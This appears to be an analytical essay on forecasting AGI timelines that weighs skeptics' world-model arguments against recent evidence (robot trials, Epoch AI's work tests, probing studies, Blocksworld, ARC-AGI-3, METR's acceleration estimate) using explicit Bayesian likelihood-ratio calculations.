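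In the same interview, Sutton said that no AI system had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero seems to be one, since it learned how Atari games worked and planned with what it had learned. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built for ARC-AGI-3 comes close to being a counterexample even to the narrower claim, because the language model chooses its own objects and rules, but only in simple games.

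### Robots and cars

LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. He points out that nobody has built a fully autonomous car that can drive anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He also said that AI can prove theorems, while robots struggle with household chores that a 10-year-old can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026).

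*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive, but it doesn't answer LeCun. His standard is a chore that the robot hasn't practiced, and a factory can prepare a robot for a fixed task.

The other result is closer to that standard. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%, and the tasks would be harder with real floors and objects. But 61 successes would be very surprising if language models had no usable knowledge of how bodies and objects move.

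The comparison with teenagers also leaves out the 16 or so years they spend moving around and watching cars before their first lesson. Dina reports a similar argument from LeCun himself, that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. This could mean that language models need more video and practice rather than a new design, and the current-approach hypothesis includes training on more kinds of data. LeCun, however, thinks the design also has to change.

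Self-driving cars illustrate the same disagreement. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia pointed out that several companies had trained their cars mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differed from real roads. He wants the agent to make those corrections itself. Relying on engineers makes progress slower and more expensive, but hasn't prevented it.

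LeCun's alternative hasn't clearly done better yet. According to 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, Quentin Garrido of AMI Labs has proposed combining a world model with a second system that chooses movements quickly. Garrido cited research with a 70% success rate on robot tasks, but the tasks differ too much to compare this figure with 96% or 61%.

### If AGI includes physical work

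A forecaster who accepts LeCun's doubts about robots has to decide which milestones they affect. If AGI means doing both intellectual and physical work, then

P(AGI by t) = P(intellectual by t) · P(physical by t, given intellectual by t)

Suppose there is a 65% chance that AI can do the intellectual work by some date and, if it can, a 40% chance that robots can do the physical work by then. The chance of both is 26%. If evidence about robots lowers the 40% to 20%, the forecast for AGI that includes physical work falls to 13%, but the forecast for intellectual work stays at 65%. The SAR milestone and the LEAP panel's definition of AGI both leave out physical work, so evidence about robots matters to those forecasts only if it helps show whether the same weakness affects intellectual work.

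The two kinds of work aren't independent, because AI that can do research could also improve robots. If that raised the 40% chance to 60%, the chance of both would be 39%.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The best recent evidence for the skeptics comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026), which doesn't involve robots. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and operations, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

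Graders' scores averaged 65% of what the standard required for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This supports Mitchell's argument in The Yale Review that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real jobs, which require people to connect tasks and adapt when circumstances change.

It also bears directly on SAR, since a researcher who can't recognize better work will have trouble improving. The findings fit METR's report that its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But neither result shows that a missing world model is the cause, since poor judgment about research could also come from too little training on tasks with no answer key, which developers might fix with known methods. Epoch's test covers one month, so it can't show how fast the gap is closing. Two Claude models already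 matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

### How long would a replacement take?

Someone can consider language models a dead end and still expect AGI fairly soon. Sutton comes close to this position. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said that he and Javed hoped to develop much better continual learning in the next couple of years. Their approach gives every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that a new example changes a few weights and leaves the rest of the system's knowledge intact. The system also keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training tests whether they are useful.

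Javed argues that delays are likely because developers would have to train new models from scratch, and these would at first perform worse than existing ones. Large companies would find that hard to accept because their products depend on present methods. A good result from a small company could change their minds, though, and Scott Alexander has pointed out that the large companies already have enough computing power to try a new idea at full scale.

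LeCun doesn't predict a very late date either. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. According to 박, he predicted in Seoul that progress would be gradual across many fields and ruled out a sudden leap to superhuman AI. These predictions are a reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but they are compatible with AGI in the 2030s.

Language models might also help researchers find the design that replaces language models. LeCun and Sutton both accept that AI does well at mathematics, and LeCun says the same of software, so they should expect AI to speed up the search for a new design. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

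In the example used earlier, the chance of reaching the milestone is 80% if present methods suffice and 30% if they don't. Becoming certain that they don't would lower the forecast from 65% to 30%. But if help from AI raised the 30% to 60%, the forecast would start at 74% and fall only to 60%. Most of the argument for long timelines therefore depends on the claim that the milestone is unlikely if present methods fall short, which is the claim skeptics support with the least evidence.

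### The record of predictions

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves with it. He believed no text explains this, so no model trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". The following year, GPT-4 easily answered questions of this kind.

| Prediction | Source | Result by December 2026 |
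|---|---|---|
| Text alone won't teach a model that an object moves with its table | LeCun, 2022 | Wrong |
| A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence | LeCun and Jacob Browning, 2022 | Untested, since frontier models also train on images and through reinforcement learning |
| AI that can't solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi won't "solve physics" | Marcus, 2025 | Untested, since later models can solve much longer puzzles |
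| Machines will do any work a person can do within 20 years | Herbert Simon, 1965 | Wrong |
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Radiologists are still in short supply |
| Models may do all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Open until January 2027 |

Marcus's remark about physics comes from *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, and Mitchell lists the last three predictions in The Yale Review.

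Marcus (2025) argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and this skeptical view has held up fairly well. Many of the biggest gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools rather than size alone. But progress has not been slow, because developers found other methods that worked, and correctly predicting that scaling would fall short didn't help anyone predict how soon they would do so.

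A list like this is a biased sample. LeCun's table example is famous because he was wrong, and people rarely share old clips of him correctly doubting that fully autonomous cars were close. Mitchell's examples of overconfident optimists have the same problem. A fair record would include every written, dated prediction, such as eggsyntax's from 2024.

Publishing a test also affects later results. Once the table example was famous, it appeared in training data, and developers could easily write thousands of similar questions, as they could with Blocksworld puzzles. A model that passes may have learned the general principle, or it may have had extra training on this one well-known weakness.

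Suppose a forecaster treats five failed skeptical predictions as independent findings, each twice as likely under the current-approach hypothesis as under the new-idea hypothesis. Their combined likelihood ratio is 32, which raises the 65% forecast to 79%. But if people mostly remember the skeptical predictions that failed, and developers fix the weaknesses that critics publish, a list of five failures might be 90% likely under the current-approach hypothesis and 75% likely under the new-idea hypothesis. The whole list then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the forecast by only 1.8 points.

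## Six findings and the forecast changes they justify

The five questions and the update rule apply to single findings as well as lists of predictions. In this section, the milestone is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), with p = 0.7, F_C = 0.8 and F_N = 0.3 for the date in question, so the forecast starts at 65%. Suppose the forecaster considers one finding at a time and already knows what AI could do in early December 2026, apart from that finding.

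The likelihood ratios below are judgments, because nobody has measured them. A reader who disagrees with one can use a different number in the same formula.

| Finding | Kind of system | Do known abilities screen it off? | Likelihood ratio (judgment) | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT has a linear board | Small network trained only on game moves | Almost entirely | 1 to 1.05 | 0 to +0.5 |
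| Probes can read latitude and longitude | Llama-2 language models from 2023 | Almost entirely | 1 to 1.05 | 0 to +0.5 |
| An orbit model's forces don't follow Newton's law | Small network trained only on simulated orbits | Partly | 0.85 to 1 | −1.8 to 0 |
| Reasoning models solve disguised Blocksworld problems | Commercial models, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly | 1 to 1.2 | 0 to +1.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 scores rise from under 1% to 100% | Frontier models of 2026 | Partly | 1.1 to 2 | +1.0 to +6.2 |
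| METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed | A company's research | Partly | None, because it mainly raises F_C | +2.4 to +9.9 |

### The Othello board in 2022 and now

The Othello result counts against one version of the new-idea hypothesis, which is that next-token prediction learns only surface statistics. Let s be the share of the new-idea hypothesis's probability that belongs to this version. Suppose researchers had a 10% chance of finding a working board if it was true and an 80% chance otherwise. Then

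likelihood ratio = 0.8 / (0.1s + 0.8(1 − s))

When Li and colleagues published the first Othello study in October 2022, ChatGPT didn't exist and many informed people took the surface-statistics view seriously. If s, the probability given to that view, was a third, the ratio was 1.41 and the forecast should have risen by 3.4 points. If s was a half, the ratio was 1.78 and the forecast should have risen by 5.3 points. By late 2026, models had solved open problems in mathematics, and an s above about 5% is hard to defend. At 5% the ratio is 1.05, and at zero it is 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

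The evidence that models trained on Othello moves represent the board grew stronger over time, but it also became less useful to forecasters. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the board in September 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, and Yuan and Søgaard published their replication in 2025.

A forecaster who ignored the Othello study in 2022 didn't end up with the wrong forecast, provided that they took account of later models' abilities. Suppose s was a third, and those abilities ruled out the surface-statistics view but were equally likely under every other view. The abilities alone would have had a ratio of 1.5 and added 3.9 points. Someone who had already added 3.4 points for Othello should have added only another 0.5. The Othello study was a reason to make most of this change early, but it is no reason to make another one now.

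### Latitude and longitude

Anyone can ask a chatbot where Lima is, so a forecaster already knows that the model stores something about Lima's location. The probe also shows that a weighted sum can extract this information. Word vectors from the 2010s also allow this, to a lesser degree, so a ratio of 1 is reasonable.

Llama-2's median error was less than a third of the error from vectors for Wikipedia articles, which may justify a slightly higher ratio. If an improvement like that was 98% likely under the current-approach hypothesis and 93% likely under the new-idea hypothesis, the ratio is 1.05. A higher ratio is hard to justify, because people who think AGI needs a new idea rarely claim that current models can't learn geography.

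Newer work on the same maps shouldn't move the forecast a second time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces, rather than straight lines, to the activations for 29,503 dated songs, books and films and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. This reveals more about the shape of the representations. But the paper reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's names of works and places and the smallest of their three models, so a forecaster learns little from it about whether better models have better maps.

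### The orbit model's wrong laws

Of the six findings, only the orbit experiment might justify lowering the forecast. An AI that does research has to find explanations nobody has written down, and a network that predicted orbits almost perfectly didn't find gravity. Vafa and colleagues also report that models with better scores on their inductive bias probe did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same world model, so the probe seems to measure something that matters in practice.

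Suppose a failure like this in a frontier model would have a probability of 0.3 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.6 under the new-idea hypothesis. The orbit model was far smaller than a frontier model and was trained on no text about physics, so suppose it has only a one-in-three chance of being a good guide to frontier models. If it isn't a good guide, assume its failure had a probability of 0.7 under either hypothesis. Its failure then has an overall probability of 0.57 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.67 under the new-idea hypothesis, a ratio of 0.85.

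Liu and colleagues' repairs suggest that the experiment's design explains the failure, which supports a ratio of 1. But the group never repeated the inductive bias probe, so it is hard to be sure that the ratio is exactly 1.

Part of this finding no longer bears on the forecast, because the recent proofs in mathematics and computer science show that language models can produce important ideas that weren't in their training data. The proofs don't show that a model can propose a new law from measurements, which is closer to what the orbit experiment tested. The lower ratio would deserve more weight for a milestone that required discoveries in physics or biology than it does for SAR.

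### Disguised Blocksworld

*PlanBench* (2022), the source of the disguised problems, points out that a standard planning program handles them the same way as the originals, because it uses only the logical structure, which is identical. A model that does well on one version and badly on the other must therefore be relying on what the words mean.

The earliest scores come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which asked two versions of GPT-3, one of them trained to follow instructions, and the open model BLOOM for the shortest plans. None of the three solved more than 1.3% of the disguised problems, and the paper suggested that the models might not be reasoning at an abstract level. In 2024, o1-preview solved about half of the problems disguised with misleading words.

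At that point, a ratio of 1.5 would have been reasonable, which would have changed the forecast by 3.9 points. Abstract reasoning was one of the main things skeptics thought language models couldn't do, and few people outside OpenAI knew how well training a model to reason would work. Forecasters now know that models trained this way write most of the code at leading AI companies and prove theorems, and both are better evidence of abstract reasoning than stacking blocks.

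Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at disguised tasks in domains it didn't recognize might justify a ratio as high as 1.2 today. A forecaster who attributes such gains to heavy training on planning problems should keep the ratio at 1.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games test something much closer to what skeptics say is missing, because the player has to work out the rules. Suppose success would refute a share s of the new-idea hypothesis and would be equally likely under the rest of it and under the current-approach hypothesis. The ratio is then

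1 / (1 − s)

Someone who thinks half of the new-idea hypothesis depends on language models being unable to learn unfamiliar rules would set s at a half and get a ratio of 2. The ratio falls to about 1.1 if they set s at a tenth, perhaps because they think the missing idea is probably something else, such as learning on the job for months.

The size and speed of the rise support a high ratio. ARC Prize reports that by November, models from three companies had scored above 97%, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%. *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that François Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward.

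But some people expected high scores without expecting AGI. Before scores rose, a commenter in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would start to do well on ARC-AGI-3, that believers and cynics would argue about it, and that Chollet would release ARC-AGI-4. For someone with that view, the scores are about equally likely under both hypotheses.

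Broader measures also rose much less than the game scores. Lee's analysis for Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 on a general index of capabilities and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 162. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models tie at 61 on a different index, though Astra needs far fewer tokens for coding tasks. If Astra had become several times better at learning in general, the differences would probably be bigger. However, most tests in such indexes give the model explicit instructions, so they might miss an improvement in working out rules.

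Marcus (2026), a prominent skeptic, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he felt vindicated that an OpenAI model was building explicit symbolic world models, as he had long said AI should. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and complained that outsiders don't know how Astra works. We therefore can't tell whether OpenAI added a fundamentally new idea, but the forecast goes up either way. If OpenAI did add one, Astra's success isn't evidence that the old methods were enough, but it means someone has already found at least one of the missing ideas, which should raise F_N.

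Chollet moved his forecast because of the speed of progress, which is a reason to raise F_C. Raising F_C from 0.8 to 0.82 would add 1.4 points to any gain from a higher p.

### METR's estimate needs a different calculation

METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns how fast progress is, and says little about whether a fundamental idea is missing. Let f be the chance that Anthropic's progress really has about doubled in speed and will stay at least that fast. Suppose that if present methods suffice, the chance of reaching the milestone by the date is 95% with the faster progress and 75% without it. Then

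F_C = 0.75 + 0.2f

The starting value of 0.8 corresponds to an f of 25%.

A forecaster who trusts METR might raise f to 85%, which gives an F_C of 0.92. METR's staff saw internal data that no other outside forecaster has seen, and Lorica notes that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. By Lifland and colleagues' calculation, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. AI should also help people look for a missing idea, but METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so a rise in F_N from 0.3 to 0.35 seems enough. The change in the forecast is

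0.7(0.92 − 0.8) + 0.3(0.35 − 0.3) = 0.099

or 9.9 points.

A more doubtful forecaster might raise f only to 40%. METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Part of the result was also already known. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had found that reasoning models followed a trend two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. This earlier finding accounts for less of METR's result than it might seem to, because METR's comparison period ran until October 2025 and so included about a year of reasoning models. With f at 40%, F_C rises to 0.83. If F_N rises to 0.31, the forecast gains 2.4 points.

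Forecasters who had expected the acceleration should change their forecasts even less. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who needed a major update had estimated badly. If f was already 75%, F_C started at 0.9, and raising f to 85% adds only 1.4 points through F_C.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already estimated how much a finding like this would matter. The author's best guess was that a fourfold productivity gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, close to the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues later inferred from METR's figures. The author thought it very unlikely that the gain was real, but said that believing it would cut their median estimate of the time until an automated coder from 4 years to about 1.3.

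To turn those medians into probabilities, suppose the milestone has the same chance of arriving each month until it does. The chance that it arrives within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median wait. The change in the median raises the chance of arrival within three years from 41% to 80%. Real forecasts don't follow this curve exactly, and the Redwood author called the numbers tentative. But no discovery about world models could move the 65% forecast that far, because even certainty that present methods suffice would add only 15 points.

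### Other starting points

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for much more doubt about present methods than p = 0.7 implies. It cites, among other reasons, the weaknesses that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 exposed in frontier models. Models have since nearly solved both tests, so that reason is now much weaker, but a reader could still have other reasons to start at p = 0.3. With the same F_C and F_N, this reader's forecast is 45%.

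Another reader might keep p at 0.7 but think that researchers would find any missing idea quickly, so they set F_N at 0.75. Their forecast starts at 78.5%. The table uses the ratio furthest from 1 for each finding and, for METR, the larger increases in F_C and F_N.

| Finding and ratio | Original inputs | p = 0.3 | F_N = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello or coordinates, 1.05 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
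| Orbits, 0.85 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1.2 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2 | +6.2 | +8.1 | +0.6 |
| METR | +9.9 | +7.1 | +9.9 |

Starting at 0.3 changes the numbers less than one might expect. ARC-AGI-3 shifts the skeptic's forecast more because the skeptic has more doubt to remove, and METR shifts it less because faster progress with present methods matters less to someone who expects them to fail.

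Changing F_N matters far more. If F_C and F_N are only five points apart, each finding about world models moves the forecast a tenth as much as it did originally, while METR's estimate moves it as much as before. Someone whose two numbers are this close should base their forecast on evidence about speed rather than on the dispute about world models.

### Two disguises, one weakness

Blocksworld is also a good example of double counting. The disguised problems came in two forms, one with misleading words and one with random strings, and early models failed at both. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 thought each failure, taken alone, had a probability of 0.6 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.9 under the new-idea hypothesis. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.44, which lowers the forecast by 9.5 points.

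But a model that depends on familiar words will usually fail with either disguise. Given the first failure, the second might have had a probability of 0.95 under the current-approach hypothesis and 0.97 under the new-idea hypothesis. The correct combined ratio is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.97) = 0.65

which lowers the forecast by 4.8 points. The first failure accounts for 4.6 of them. Treating the failures as independent roughly doubles the change.

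Double counting the failures could also distort the forecast after a newer model succeeded. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-preview did far better than earlier models with both disguises. If its success made the old failures irrelevant and deserved a ratio of 1.5, the forecast should have ended up 3.9 points above where it was before any of these tests. A forecaster who had double counted the failures and then multiplied by 1.5 would have ended up 4.6 points below that starting point. Even a forecaster who had counted the failures correctly would have needed a ratio of about 2.3 for the success, because it also had to cancel the earlier reduction.

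The rows of the first table overlap too, so a forecaster can't add them up. Training models to reason at length probably contributed to the gains on both Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-3, and the faster progress METR found at Anthropic may partly reflect the same improvements. A forecaster who has counted the ARC-AGI-3 rise at a ratio of 2 has little reason to add anything for Blocksworld.
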